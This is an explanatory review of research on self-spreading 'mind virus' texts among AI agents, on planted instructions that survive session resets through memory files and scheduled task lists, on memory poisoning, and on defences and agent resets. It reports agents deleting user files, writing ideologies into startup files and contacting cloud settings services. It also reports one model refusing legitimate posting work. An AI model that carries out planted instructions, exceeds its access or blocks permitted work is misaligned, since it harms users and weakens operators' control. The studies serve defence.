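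The researchers also tried to evolve texts that would get past the warning. They tested more than 150 texts over 15 rounds against agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop. One version of the advertisement infected the next agent in about 5% of meetings. By the 1/p rule, it would need 20 meetings per agent, but the rule doesn't apply because the text never reached a second hop.

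Papadopoulos and colleagues think the warning worked because all their successful texts needed an explicit instruction to spread, which is what the warning describes. A text that led agents to spread it without such an instruction might get through, as might one built on an existing jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its rules). The warning was also in a file that the agent could rewrite. Putting it in instructions that only the operator can change would be safer, because an agent that followed a planted text couldn't delete the warning.

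Resistance varied widely between models. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread the action texts. Even the first agent, with the text already in its persona file, refused to follow it, removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its persona file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models tended to resist better, but the researchers conclude that capability alone is a poor guide. They had evolved the texts on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models may look safer than they are. To check this for Sonnet, they evolved new texts against it, which also failed.

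Harmful content spread less easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 never passed on the overtly harmful ideologies, and the researchers couldn't evolve a text that made it steal secrets and spread, though they had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. But Haiku did spread a text that made it delete the user's files, because the text presented the deletion as routine housekeeping and a model can only refuse to do harm that it recognises.

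Infection also depended on how the agents were set up. Agents with an empty persona file were easier to infect than agents with the default one. A queue of programming tasks reduced spread, mainly because infected agents came across their old project files, started working and forgot to pass the text on. This protection depends on distraction, so it may not hold for agents that finish their work or have time to talk. A detailed personality, such as a pirate's, didn't protect agents from the action texts. Telling agents that they were talking to strangers on a social network made them more suspicious and substantially lowered the infection rate.

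### The six-agent coding team

In their other experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave six agents a shared folder and a list of programming tasks. One agent was infected through its system prompt and could only send messages. The other five could run commands, edit files and write to one another. Each agent had 30 turns in one continuous conversation. At the end, the researchers told the healthy agents that a wipe was imminent and gave them one more turn to save what mattered to them. A judge scored each memory file from 0 to 3 for support of the ideology, and only a 3 counted as infection.

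In the team, an infection could persist in the conversation, and the first infected agent could keep repeating its message. When that agent could reach every teammate, the benign ideologies spread in both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash teams, while the harmful ones spread mainly among the Gemini agents. When it could reach only one go-between, adoption was low because the idea usually failed to spread from the go-between to the others. In the chain, a text had to be more effective at each meeting because the infected agent had only ten turns and couldn't return to reinforce the message.

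The final turn before the wipe is similar to the saving that Kimi's help page recommends before a daily reset. In this experiment, infected agents could use that turn to record the ideology, so asking agents to save before a reset may make a temporary infection last.

The team also shows that a reset may have to reach many places. In trials with the AI supremacy text, agents running Gemini 3 Flash often wrote it into a start-up file that runs when someone opens a command line, or created programs to copy it into other files. Emptying the agents' memory files would have left both in place. More serious actions were rare, but in one trial out of 20, an agent sent a command to the service that holds the cloud server's settings.

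### From the chain to real networks

Conditions in the chain favoured infection. Most agents started with no job, almost no files and another agent already waiting to talk, whereas agents in actual use may have long histories, fixed instructions and few conversations with strangers. Some systems also don't let agents edit their own system prompt, which was the main route for the action texts. The researchers used a language model to evolve nearly all the texts, so a skilled attacker might write more effective ones.

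To test a more realistic setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents. An infected agent now had to publish a post that would infect a reader. They found posts that infected one reader, but none that infected a second, even when the agents' persona files were empty. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and they mixed the planted text with other topics before reposting it. The researchers had more success only when they replaced persuasion with ordinary malware, a script that overwrote the persona file of any agent that ran it. Posts advertising the script infected the next agent about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, though they tested only a single hop.

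They also searched Moltbook itself, using posts collected up to March 2026. After they removed a spam campaign, about 700,000 posts remained, and a language model flagged roughly 2,000 of them as attempts to start something self-spreading. Nearly all the related activity came from a few accounts that posted repeatedly, and it faded when they stopped. One invented religion lasted slightly longer, but people may have helped to spread it. The search matched posts by keywords and similar wording, so it could have missed a text that changed as it spread.

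Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. A mind virus takes considerable effort to create and may not work on a different model. When a team of agents shares one machine, an attacker who controls one agent already has access to the machine and gains little by infecting the others. The researchers expect the risk to grow as companies connect more specialised agents, because an attacker might then have to go through several agents to reach one with valuable permissions.

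They also expect an established infection to be hard to remove, because operators would have to reset most of the infected agents at once to keep the rest from reinfecting the clean ones. In the chain, a reset would have meant restoring the persona file as well as ending the session. The researchers didn't try such a reset, but they suggest that something like their warning could act as a vaccine. If warned agents can't catch the infection again, operators could reset them one at a time.

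## Fresh sessions that read a planted instruction again

In the virus chain, an agent met a stranger after its conversation ended, so the results depended both on whether a text survived the wipe and on whether it persuaded the stranger. Xu and colleagues studied survival alone with CarryoverBench, a benchmark that exposes an assistant to a planted instruction once, ends the session, and counts how many of five fresh sessions act on it.

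The benchmark covers 12 everyday jobs for a personal assistant, such as sorting email, booking travel and reviewing code. The attacker only hides text in something the assistant reads for the job, such as an email or a product page. Of the 101 attack tasks, 35 only test whether the assistant obeys immediately. The other 66 try to leave something behind, 30 in the task list that scheduled wake-ups use and 36 in the memory file.

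### Planting and triggering

An attack that plants an instruction for a later session has two steps. In planting, the agent writes the instruction into one of its files. In triggering, a later session reads the file and follows the instruction. The overall success rate is the planting rate multiplied by the triggering rate among planted instructions. For example, Qwen3-235B wrote 24 of the 36 memory instructions into its file and followed 19 of those 24 in at least one later session, so the attack succeeded in 53% of cases.

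Different models could respond very differently to the same email. One email, disguised as a colleague's request, asked the assistant to add a recurring status report containing an outside link to its task list. An agent running GLM-5 added the task and sent the link at its next wake-up. An agent running GPT-5.4 flagged the request for the user to review and did not change the task list.

Xu and colleagues ran the benchmark on Nanobot, a small open-source assistant similar to OpenClaw. Each later session started a new agent with the old files but no conversation history. In the wake-up tests, the agent received only Nanobot's standard wake-up prompt. In the memory tests, it received an ordinary follow-up request, such as an order for one more item, that didn't mention the memory file. A program checked whether the agent's tool calls used the attacker's addresses. The program could miss an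 address that the agent had reworded, so Xu and colleagues advise using the rates to compare models, not as exact levels of risk.

| Model | Planted in the task list (of 30) | Acted on in sessions 1 to 5 | Planted in memory (of 36) | Acted on in sessions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 (3%) | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 (8%) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 (10%) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 8 (22%) | 6, 8, 6, 8, 6 |
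| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (60%) | 17, 16, 15, 15, 15 | 17 (47%) | 11, 11, 11, 12, 13 |
| GLM-5 | 12 (40%) | 11, 11, 11, 11, 10 | 9 (25%) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 (93%) | 23, 23, 23, 23, 21 | 24 (67%) | 16, 17, 17, 14, 15 |

The models differed most in how often an instruction was planted, which ranged from 3% to 93% for the task list. Once an instruction was there, every model usually acted on it. In the first session after planting, the rate ranged from 82% for Qwen3-235B to 100% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although these two had only four planted tasks between them. The rate for instructions planted in memory was lower, between 44% and 100%.

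### Why the instruction did not fade

Agents acted on planted instructions about as often in the fifth fresh session as in the first. Across the five models, they acted on 40 of the 61 planted memory notes in the first session and 41 in the fifth. For the task list, they acted on 55 of 62 in the first session and 50 in the fifth. Xu and colleagues conclude that planted instructions do not measurably decay. The small drop for the task list may be chance. If it were real and continued at the same pace, the number would halve in about 29 wake-ups, or more than 14 hours at the default interval.

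The reset clears only the conversation, and the attack doesn't depend on the conversation once the instruction is planted. Every fresh session therefore starts from almost the same text and usually does the same thing. Five rounds are equivalent to only two and a half hours of ordinary wake-ups, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over weeks, when an agent's files fill up with other material.

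The wording of Nanobot's prompts probably raised the rates. Nanobot places the memory file in the system prompt under a heading that tells the model to apply saved preferences automatically, without asking for confirmation, and its wake-up prompt repeats the instruction not to ask. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), another benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, points to a more general cause. Developers train models to trust the system prompt more than the output of tools. An instruction that arrived in a web page gains this trust when it returns from memory as part of the system prompt, so defences that look for instructions in tool outputs miss it.

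GLM-5 was the partial exception, acting on only four of its nine planted memory notes. It hesitated to send anything to an unfamiliar address without the user's approval, but it didn't detect that the notes were planted. This caution also stopped legitimate work. After a planted note directed it to copy every published social media post to an outside address, it told the user in the next session that it couldn't publish posts, although it had published two in the previous session. During wake-ups, when it had no user to ask, it acted on 11 of its 12 planted tasks.

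### Scheduled wake-ups as a route back

The agent wakes every 30 minutes in a fresh session, so it resets 48 times a day, compared with once a day under the schedule described earlier. Each time, it may carry out a task in the file, and a shorter interval would give it more chances to do so. In Castro and Liskov's system, frequent restarts leave an intruder less time, but here the agent reads the instruction at each restart.

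Nanobot skips a wake-up if the task list is empty. A planted task can therefore start a series of unattended sessions in an assistant that previously had none.

Notes in the memory file depended much more on what the user asked for. In a separate experiment with GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B, Xu and colleagues planted the notes once, restored the poisoned emails and pages to clean versions, and made four copies of each workspace. Each copy received a different request:

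| Request in the fresh session | GLM-5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| The original request again | 4 of 6 | 16 of 28 |
| The original request in other words | 5 of 6 | 15 of 28 |
| A different request in the same field | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| An unrelated request | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The main benchmark repeated a closely related request in every round, so its memory rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. A planted note about payments may do nothing for weeks and then take effect when the user next places an order, while a task in the task list can run without a user request.

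Some assistants run wake-ups inside the user's current conversation instead of in a fresh session. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement in a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. During a wake-up, the agent read a post on an isolated copy of Moltbook. The post contained no instructions, only false claims, such as that a software version with a known security flaw was ready to use. The agent then did some unrelated tasks, and in some runs the researchers asked it to save its memories. They then opened a new session and asked for advice on the same subject.

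When nobody asked the agent to save anything, the false claim never reached long-term memory or influenced the new session. When the user asked the agent to review the day and save useful findings, it saved the claim in 91% of runs, and the claim misled the agent in 76% of fresh sessions. With web search, that fell to 42%. When the misleading post was mixed with 19 harmless ones, the agent saved the claim in 29% of runs and later followed it in 18%.

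These results agree with Xu and colleagues' explanation, since the file carried the influence rather than the conversation. They also add to the doubts about asking agents to save their work before a reset. The study used only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After it ended, OpenClaw's developers proposed removing uneventful wake-ups from the conversation record. False claims differ from infections because they contain no instruction to pass them on.

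If each wake-up ran in a fresh session, what the agent reads would stay out of the user's conversation. OpenClaw documents an option for this, and another that skips the workspace files loaded at the start of a session. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the heartbeat in its Hermes assistant continues the current conversation, while each scheduled job starts a fresh session. But a fresh session can still find a planted task if it opens the task list.

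### Three defences made of text

Xu and colleagues tested three defences on three of the models. The first added cautionary principles to the agent's instructions, including a rule that only the user's current message may authorise changes that affect future sessions. The second told the agent that it could inspect, edit or delete the contents of its memory file and task list. The third had the harness wrap both files in a label describing them as untrusted data, not instructions, whenever the model read them. This table gives the results for the cautionary principles and the label, combining the task list and the memory file:

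| Model (66 tasks each) | No defence | Cautionary principles | Untrusted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52 planted, 44 triggered | 59 planted, 51 triggered | 37 planted, 32 triggered |
| GLM-5 | 21 planted, 16 triggered | 2 planted, 1 triggered | 14 planted, 8 triggered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 planted, 11 triggered | none planted | 2 planted, 2 triggered |

The cautionary principles almost eliminated planting with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Qwen3-235B planted more instructions with them than without them. The principles did little to stop an agent from acting on an instruction already in its files. Qwen3-235B acted on 85% of planted instructions without a defence and on 86% with either the principles or the label.

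The principles also made the agents less useful. Xu and colleagues scored how much of the user's legitimate job each agent completed during an attack. With the principles, the score fell from 88% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 92% to 87% for Qwen3-235B and from 93% to 92% for GLM-5. With the label, scores rose slightly for all three models.

It isn't clear why the label reduced planting. The harness leaves empty files unlabelled, so an agent whose files started out empty would have seen no label before it wrote to them. Some of the reduction may be variation between runs. The label's one apparent effect on triggering, with GLM-5's task list, may also be variation between runs, because a repeat without the label showed a similar deviation.

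Permission to edit the files reduced planting somewhat, from 93% to 70% for Qwen3-235B's task list. But no agent used the permission to change or delete a planted entry in the five later sessions. The same instruction also told the agents to follow the files' contents, with exceptions "when necessary", so it gave them little encouragement to inspect the entries.

*Bad Memory* (2026), a study of two agent systems and four models, found that some agents removed planted text from their files or added their own security rules. But some moved the risky instruction to a more trusted location, where it might have more influence. The study also found that a model might refuse an instruction but still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could follow it. An operator who sees a refusal in a log therefore still has to check the files.

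All three defences reach the model as text, alongside the instruction they are meant to counter. Xu and colleagues think preventing triggering will probably require a control outside the model, such as a program that checks writes to persistent files. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, that a mark only the model reads can't be relied on because attackers who adapt their text to a defence have often defeated warnings placed in the context.

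### The same notes in a second runtime

To see whether the problem was specific to Nanobot, Xu and colleagues ran the 36 memory tasks on Hermes with four of the models. They left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because its response times varied too much. The share of tasks in which the agent both stored the note and later acted on it fell for every model, but never to zero:

| Model | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
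| Qwen3-235B | 53% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 6% |
| GLM-5 | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 3% |

Hermes has its own protections for memory, but Xu and colleagues found no sign that they caused the improvement. Its scanner for suspicious content flagged none of the 89 files containing attacks. Its periodic review of the memory file never removed or replaced an entry. Because the trigger for that review starts over with each session, an agent that resets often may never reach it. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models themselves, which recognised the attacks more often when Hermes gave them more tools.

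In Hermes, triggering declined for two models. Qwen3-235B acted on eight of its 12 stored notes in the first fresh session and on three or four in each later one. GLM-5 went from two of nine to none. The planted notes were still in memory, but the agents had found files left by earlier sessions, such as copies of sent messages, and concluded that the job was finished. If an operator had cleared the old messages but kept the memory file, the agents would have had no sign that the job was done.

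### Memory that forgets

Some agents keep a limited record of recent events and drop the oldest entries as new ones arrive, which should eventually remove a planted instruction. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this apparent defence in *Zombie Agents* with two small, fast models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Their agents did three tasks that led them to a poisoned web page, then 20 unrelated tasks.

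Ordinary planted instructions disappeared once the record was full. The researchers then wrote one that sent the agent back to the poisoned page in every round. This kept a fresh copy in the record, and the instruction was still present after all 20 tasks. Clearing the whole record would remove it, but deleting only entries older than a day would not.

Yang and colleagues also tested agents that store experiences in a database and retrieve those most similar to the current request. They worded the planted text to resemble many different requests, so the agent could retrieve it even during unrelated work. In CarryoverBench, by contrast, planted notes took effect only when the new request closely matched the old one. The two studies used different memory systems and texts. Xu and colleagues' planted notes mostly concerned one kind of job, while Yang and colleagues' instruction applied to every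 action.

The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when agents stored their raw history, and 3% to 15% of the time when they stored short reflections or lessons instead. This is encouraging for designs that condense memory at each reset, but Yang and colleagues had not written their attack text to survive summarising, and a more careful attacker might do so.

Like Xu and colleagues, they found that defences in the prompt helped little. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time with each of three such defences. One of them marked the web page as untrusted but not the retrieved memories, so it offered no protection against an instruction already in memory.

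### Blocking re-entry

If warnings in the context are too weak, the harness can refuse to show the model a suspect file. Zha and Wang (2026) propose such a defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. They argue that a planted instruction does harm in three steps: attacker-influenced text goes into a file, a later session loads the file into the model's context, and the model then takes a high-risk action. High-risk actions include messaging other agents, running commands, changing permissions and writing to memory that future sessions will load. None of the three steps is suspicious by itself, so ordinary permissions can't distinguish an attack from normal work.

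The harness labels a file tainted if it came from outside or if a session wrote it after reading something from outside. It does not load a tainted file into any session that can still take high-risk actions. A separate program may still check the file and return a short result, such as an error code, because the file's text never reaches the model.

The rule misses some cases and would handle others badly, so it needs additions. Core settings are read-only while the agent runs. The agent's notes go into a waiting area that no session loads automatically, and the harness moves an entry into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format and has an approved source, a limited scope and an expiry date. A free-form instruction about future behaviour doesn't qualify. Agents also often have to read a web page or email for the first time, and the rule can't catch this because there was no earlier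 write to a file. After such a reading, the session can use its high-risk powers only for particular actions that a person approves.

In the recipe example, agent A opens the page that asks agents to sign their messages "marmalade". The harness then treats A's session as contaminated. A can still summarise the recipe for its user, but it can't message agent B or add the signature to its trusted memory. If A writes the recipe and the signature into an ordinary file, the harness labels that file tainted. A reset restores A's abilities, but after that the harness won't load the file unless A gives them up again.

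In this design, a session can regain its powers only through a reset or a check made outside the model. The reset clears the conversation, and the rule stops the files from bringing the instruction back. This works only if the labels survive the reset, so they have to be stored where the agent can't change them. The label store and the harness become part of the trusted base, along with the program that starts the new session.

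Zha and Wang prove that, under this design, no text from an attacker can complete the three-step sequence, however many agents or files it passes through. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The harness controls every route by which a file can reach the model, and every high-risk action.
- Labels last across sessions and stay with a file if someone renames it.
- The system can tell clean files from outside ones when it starts.
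- Only a mechanism outside the model can remove a label, and everything a contaminated session writes counts as tainted.

The guarantee is therefore about what the harness permits and holds even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, which is its main advantage over the textual defences. The proof assumes that the harness denies every high-risk action in a contaminated session, but the design also lets a person approve one. If a person approves a planted request by mistake, the proof doesn't cover that action.

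The evidence that the design works in practice is limited. Zha and Wang built attacks on three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still preparing fixes. In each framework, a single message started an infection that spread through three agents via scheduled wake-ups, with no further human involvement. They tested the defence on only one framework. They report that it stopped every attack they demonstrated and didn't disrupt ordinary work, but they give no figures for how many attacks they tried, how often the harness refused legitimate actions or how much it slowed the agents.

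The number of refusals matters because many useful jobs require reading something from outside and then acting on it. An assistant that sorts email could no longer reply on its own after opening the first message, and a user who has to approve every reply may start approving them without looking. Opening a colleague's file would trigger the same restriction. The rule is this strict because, in the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants with private memories infected one another solely through documents that their users exchanged. Running CarryoverBench's 12 jobs with and without the rule would show how much ordinary work it prevents.

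The rule also covers only what passes through the harness. An attack can persist on the host machine, outside the agent's files. For example, the experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) copies itself onto each machine it takes over and runs there as a separate program.

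## Restarting long-running agents, and what is lost

An operator who learns that an agent has picked up something false can end its session, or leave it running and tell the agent to ignore what it read. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested both remedies on models that a user had pressed to accept a wrong answer. Telling a model to start over rarely undid the effect of the pressure, while deleting the conversation always did. But deleting a long-running agent's conversation also discards much of its useful state, including any work in progress. The usual way to save that state is a note written just before the reset, and the false information can get into the note too.

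### Telling a model to start over

Shnaidman took 500 multiple-choice questions each from TruthfulQA, a test set about common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder one covering many academic fields. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer at random. In the test conversation, the user first suggested that this answer might be right, then claimed to be pretty sure of it, and finally insisted on it. The model answered after each message. The user then asked the model twice to ignore the earlier preference, mildly and then firmly, and posed the question again.

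A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so Shnaidman could read off the probability of each answer letter and calculate how much of the pressure remained:

gap = p(wrong answer after the attempted recovery) − p(wrong answer in a fresh conversation)

The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, gave the chosen wrong answers on MMLU-Pro an average probability of 9% in a fresh conversation. This rose to 93% under pressure and fell only to 73% after the request to start over, about 63 points above its level in the fresh conversation.

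Seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters were run on both test sets, giving 14 pairs of model and test set. A pair counted as recovered only if its averages were close to those of a fresh conversation on five measures: the gap, accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and two measures of the model's confidence. For example, the gap had to be within 2.5 points of zero, and accuracy could be at most one point lower than in a fresh conversation.

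| What happened before the model answered again | Pairs that recovered (of 14) |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to start over and ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| The user admitted that the earlier claim was wrong | 2 |
| The system prompt warned the model to ignore unsupported claims | 2 |
| The user asked the model to verify its answer first | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
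| A rebuilt statement of facts replaced the conversation | 12 |
| Shnaidman deleted the conversation | 14 |
| Shnaidman cut everything except the final request | 14 |

Deletion was almost certain to work, because the model then reads the same prompt as in the fresh conversation used as the standard. In another experiment, Shnaidman took five pairs with large gaps and removed the user's messages one at a time, strongest first, always keeping the final request to start over. The average gap was 46 points with the full conversation, 41 without the strongest message, and 28 without the two strongest, which left only one hesitant suggestion before that request. The gap reached zero only when all three messages were gone.

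Each model's answers stayed in the conversation along with the user's claims, so Shnaidman cannot tell how much the models were deferring to the user and how much they were staying consistent with their earlier answers. Either would be a problem for an agent, because its context contains both the planted text and its own earlier compliance.

The results for the summary and the rebuilt statement are best cases. Shnaidman wrote both texts in advance, and neither names the wrong answer. The summary notes that the conversation discussed some options and that no user claim counts as verified evidence. The rebuilt statement gives the question and the options, lists no verified evidence, and excludes the user's claims as unsupported. A model that summarises its own conversation might repeat the false claim, perhaps as an established fact.

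Mentioning a claim in order to reject it is also risky. In one control, the user only called the wrong answer unsupported or incorrect. After a request to start over, the models still gave that answer an average probability of 17%, compared with 10% in a fresh conversation and 40% when the user had pushed for it. A note that lists ideas the agent has rejected may therefore make the next session slightly more likely to accept them.

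Shnaidman found that adding trusted evidence to the conversation was one way to recover without deleting anything. Accuracy was 37% after a request to start over and 93% with the added evidence. But the evidence came from the benchmark's reference answers. An operator would need an equally reliable independent source, and most of an agent's work has no reference answers.

These were small, older models answering multiple-choice questions, and some recovered well on one of the tests. On TruthfulQA, the largest Qwen model gave the wrong answers a probability of 93% under pressure and only 11% after the request to start over. Current agents may recover more often. The user's claims were also just false statements, whereas a planted instruction tells the agent to do something. Still, the results fit those of Xu and colleagues, whose added warnings did little to stop agents acting on instructions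 already in their files. To be sure that a text no longer influences an agent, an operator has to remove it.

### Sessions that end every hour

Operators already restart long-running agents for reasons unrelated to security. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a conversation that lasts for hours eventually becomes too long. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation and the session continues from the summary.

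In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed agents alone on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring, gave them no task, and watched them for 30 hours. Whenever an agent stopped, a program sent a message asking it to continue. With compaction alone, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers ended each session after an hour. Five minutes before the end, the program warned the agent that a reset was coming and told it to update its memory files.

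Each agent kept two such files. One held techniques and knowledge, and the harness put all of it in the system prompt of the next session. The other was a log of events. The harness loaded only a one-line summary of each entry, but the agent could open the file for the details. The agent also kept any programs it had written, but the island returned to its starting state every hour.

Cloos and colleagues report that hourly resets helped with the idling, but they give no figures. Some agents also idled for periods in the main experiment, replying to each request to continue with a single punctuation mark, though they often described this in their transcripts as deliberate rest. The report is useful because the team ran agents for hundreds of hours, but it isn't a controlled comparison between fresh sessions and summaries.

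They measured how much the notes helped. After 30 hours, each of 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 had an hour to pursue a set goal on a fresh copy of the island, with its notes. Another 13 agents did the same with empty memory files. Both groups ran the same model, so any difference came from the files.

| Goal | With 30 hours of notes | With empty files |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
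| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

If an operator resets everything, the agent starts again with empty files, so the table shows what is lost when everything is wiped in this setting. It doesn't show what is lost through the hourly resets, because no group ran for 30 hours without them.

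Deleting a single item from the notes could hurt an agent's performance just as much. The island had enough blocks for two towers, and agents could make more blocks by throwing the rock hard. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent lost its note about throwing in mid-jump and took 19 minutes instead of one minute to land a block on the highest point.

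The notes could also do harm, because a reset that keeps them also keeps their mistakes. One agent had recorded that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that it should throw them into a stack instead. This false belief made it one of the worst builders in its group, and its tallest towers became significantly higher once the researchers removed the belief. The memory file included instructions to separate verified facts from guesses and to correct anything that proved wrong, but agents rarely deleted what they had written.

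### Sessions that end when the agent chooses

An agent restarted every hour may be interrupted in the middle of a difficult step. *OptiMAS* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents choose when to restart. In this system, one agent improves a team of others by studying records of their failures and rewriting their prompts and division of labour. It reads more than a million tokens (pieces of words) per round, which is more than most models can take in at once, so all the agents have a tool that ends the current phase of work and starts a new one.

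When an agent calls the tool, it writes a progress report and a list of remaining tasks. A language model then summarises the whole phase under set headings, including the goal, completed work, decisions and the reasons for them, failed approaches and why they failed, and exact names or passages the agent will need again. The harness clears the conversation, rebuilds the system prompt and opens the next phase with a message that combines the report, the tasks and the summary. The agent's total step count carries over, so it can't run indefinitely by resetting itself.

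The harness intervenes if the agent waits too long to reset. For GPT-5 Nano, which has a 128,000-token context window, it suggests a reset at 126,000 tokens and blocks every tool except those for resetting or finishing at 127,000. At 128,000, it has a model summarise the middle of the conversation and keeps the opening messages and the latest exchange word for word. The limits are only 1,000 tokens apart and a single long tool result can add thousands, so an agent may go from no warning to a forced summary in one step, without having written a report. The harness also forces a reset if an agent keeps producing text without using any tools.

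An agent that chooses when to reset can do so between two pieces of work, when it has little unfinished. For security, though, the agent's choice can only supplement a timer, because an infected agent might put off its reset. Castro and Liskov put their watchdog timer out of the intruder's reach for this reason. The limits in OptiMAS depend mostly on the length of the conversation, so an agent that works slowly reaches them late. An operator could let an agent reset early but never later than a deadline set outside it.

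Cheng and colleagues didn't compare chosen resets with fixed ones, or either with plain compaction. A fresh session is also less different from a summarised one than it sounds, because each new phase in OptiMAS starts from a summary of the last one. This removes the old wording but may keep what it conveyed.

### Four ways an agent's memory gets worse

The idling in Cloos and colleagues' study developed within a conversation, and ending the conversation helped. As with software aging, a restart cleared something that had built up in the running process. But stored notes can also deteriorate, and a restart leaves them unchanged. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) divided this second kind of deterioration into four types in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*.

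Compression aging happens when a memory system shortens what it stores. It must choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter, and each later rewrite can drop more. Interference aging happens even if nothing is lost, because similar entries pile up until the agent retrieves the wrong one, such as another client's budget. In revision aging, the agent uses an old version of a fact that has changed, or fails to work out something that depends on the whole history, such as how often a meeting has moved. Maintenance aging results from something the operator does to the agent, such as replacing the model that manages its memory.

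Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with several GPT and Claude models on simulated work lasting 50 sessions, in fields such as research, software planning and travel. They planted facts in the sessions, changed some of them later, and asked questions at intervals. Because they had planted the facts, they could use rules to check whether an answer was right and whether the correct fact was still in memory.

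No system did well on all four types. A memory that kept a running summary had lost 88% of the facts by the end with GPT-4o mini and 56% with the newer GPT-6 Luna. When the agent managed its own notes, the same change of model cut the loss from 76% to 9%, and moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 cut it from 17% to 1%. Systems that stored and searched the raw conversation lost no facts, but their accuracy on unchanged facts fell by 20 to 37 points, depending on the system and the model, as similar material accumulated. They also gave an outdated value for more than half of the facts that had changed.

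The low losses for self-managed notes are encouraging for agents that write their own handovers. But each simulated session contained only about 1,700 to 2,000 words, far less than an agent reads in an hour of programming or web research. An agent that has to condense much more would probably lose more.

The maintenance losses depended on which model wrote the memory. When another model took over in session 30, the systems that searched raw text lost nothing. In one memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had maintained and regularly condensed, the share of facts retained ended up 64 percentage points lower than it would have been without the change. A generally stronger model can lose more when it takes over, because the loss depends on how it rewrites the notes it inherits.

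Zhu and colleagues did not test resets, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from how they define each type.

| Type of aging | Ending the session but keeping the memory | Emptying the memory as well |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Can cause it, because every reset adds another round of condensing | Stops it, but removes every remaining detail |
| Interference | Removes competing text from the conversation, not from storage | Cures it |
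| Revision | Causes it if the latest correction was only in the conversation | Removes outdated values along with current ones |
| Maintenance | Causes it if the restart also brings in a different model | Causes it, since emptying the memory is this kind of event |

Interference is the only one of these problems that a reset straightforwardly fixes, and the reset must empty the memory or at least remove many of the similar entries. Frequent resets are likely to lose more detail to compression. An agent that resets every hour condenses its work 24 times a day, and a detail has to survive each rewrite to last until the next morning. Storing the full record alongside the short note, as in the island agents' event log, would help, but the agent must still recognize that it needs the detail and look it up.

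A reset agent often fails to detect when its notes have left something out. Zhu and colleagues also turned their questions into tasks, so that an agent might have to write an email to "my gym" instead of answering which gym the user goes to. Accuracy fell, even in the earliest sessions. Most of the wrong replies still looked complete, with a placeholder or another entry's value in place of the right one, and the agent asked the user in only a minority of these cases. An operator therefore can't rely on a reset agent to report gaps in its notes.

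### What disappears with the conversation

Suppose an agent has spent three hours speeding up the checkout page of an online shop. A reset arrives, and the agent's note reads "Checkout page is slow. Stored copies of prices now expire after 30 seconds. Next, look at the database." The note is accurate, but the conversation also contained the following:

- **Unfinished reasoning:** the agent had narrowed the delay to two database queries and was comparing them.
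- **The reason for a decision:** it chose 30 seconds because the shop changes some prices every minute.
- **A failed attempt:** it had tried storing whole pages, which showed customers one another's baskets.
- **A user's correction:** the user had told it to leave the payment code alone.
- **A commitment to another agent:** it had promised not to change the orders table until a second agent finished moving the data.

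The next session may raise the limit to ten minutes, try storing whole pages again, edit the payment code, and change the orders table while the second agent is using it. None of these actions would look wrong to an agent that had read only the note.

Nobody seems to have measured the value of unfinished reasoning. The five-minute warning on the island gave agents a chance to write theirs down, but took up to a twelfth of each session. Some of it probably can't be written down in that time, because the agent may not yet know which of its ideas matter. Resetting at a natural break avoids much of the loss, just as a long calculation loses nothing if it restarts right after saving.

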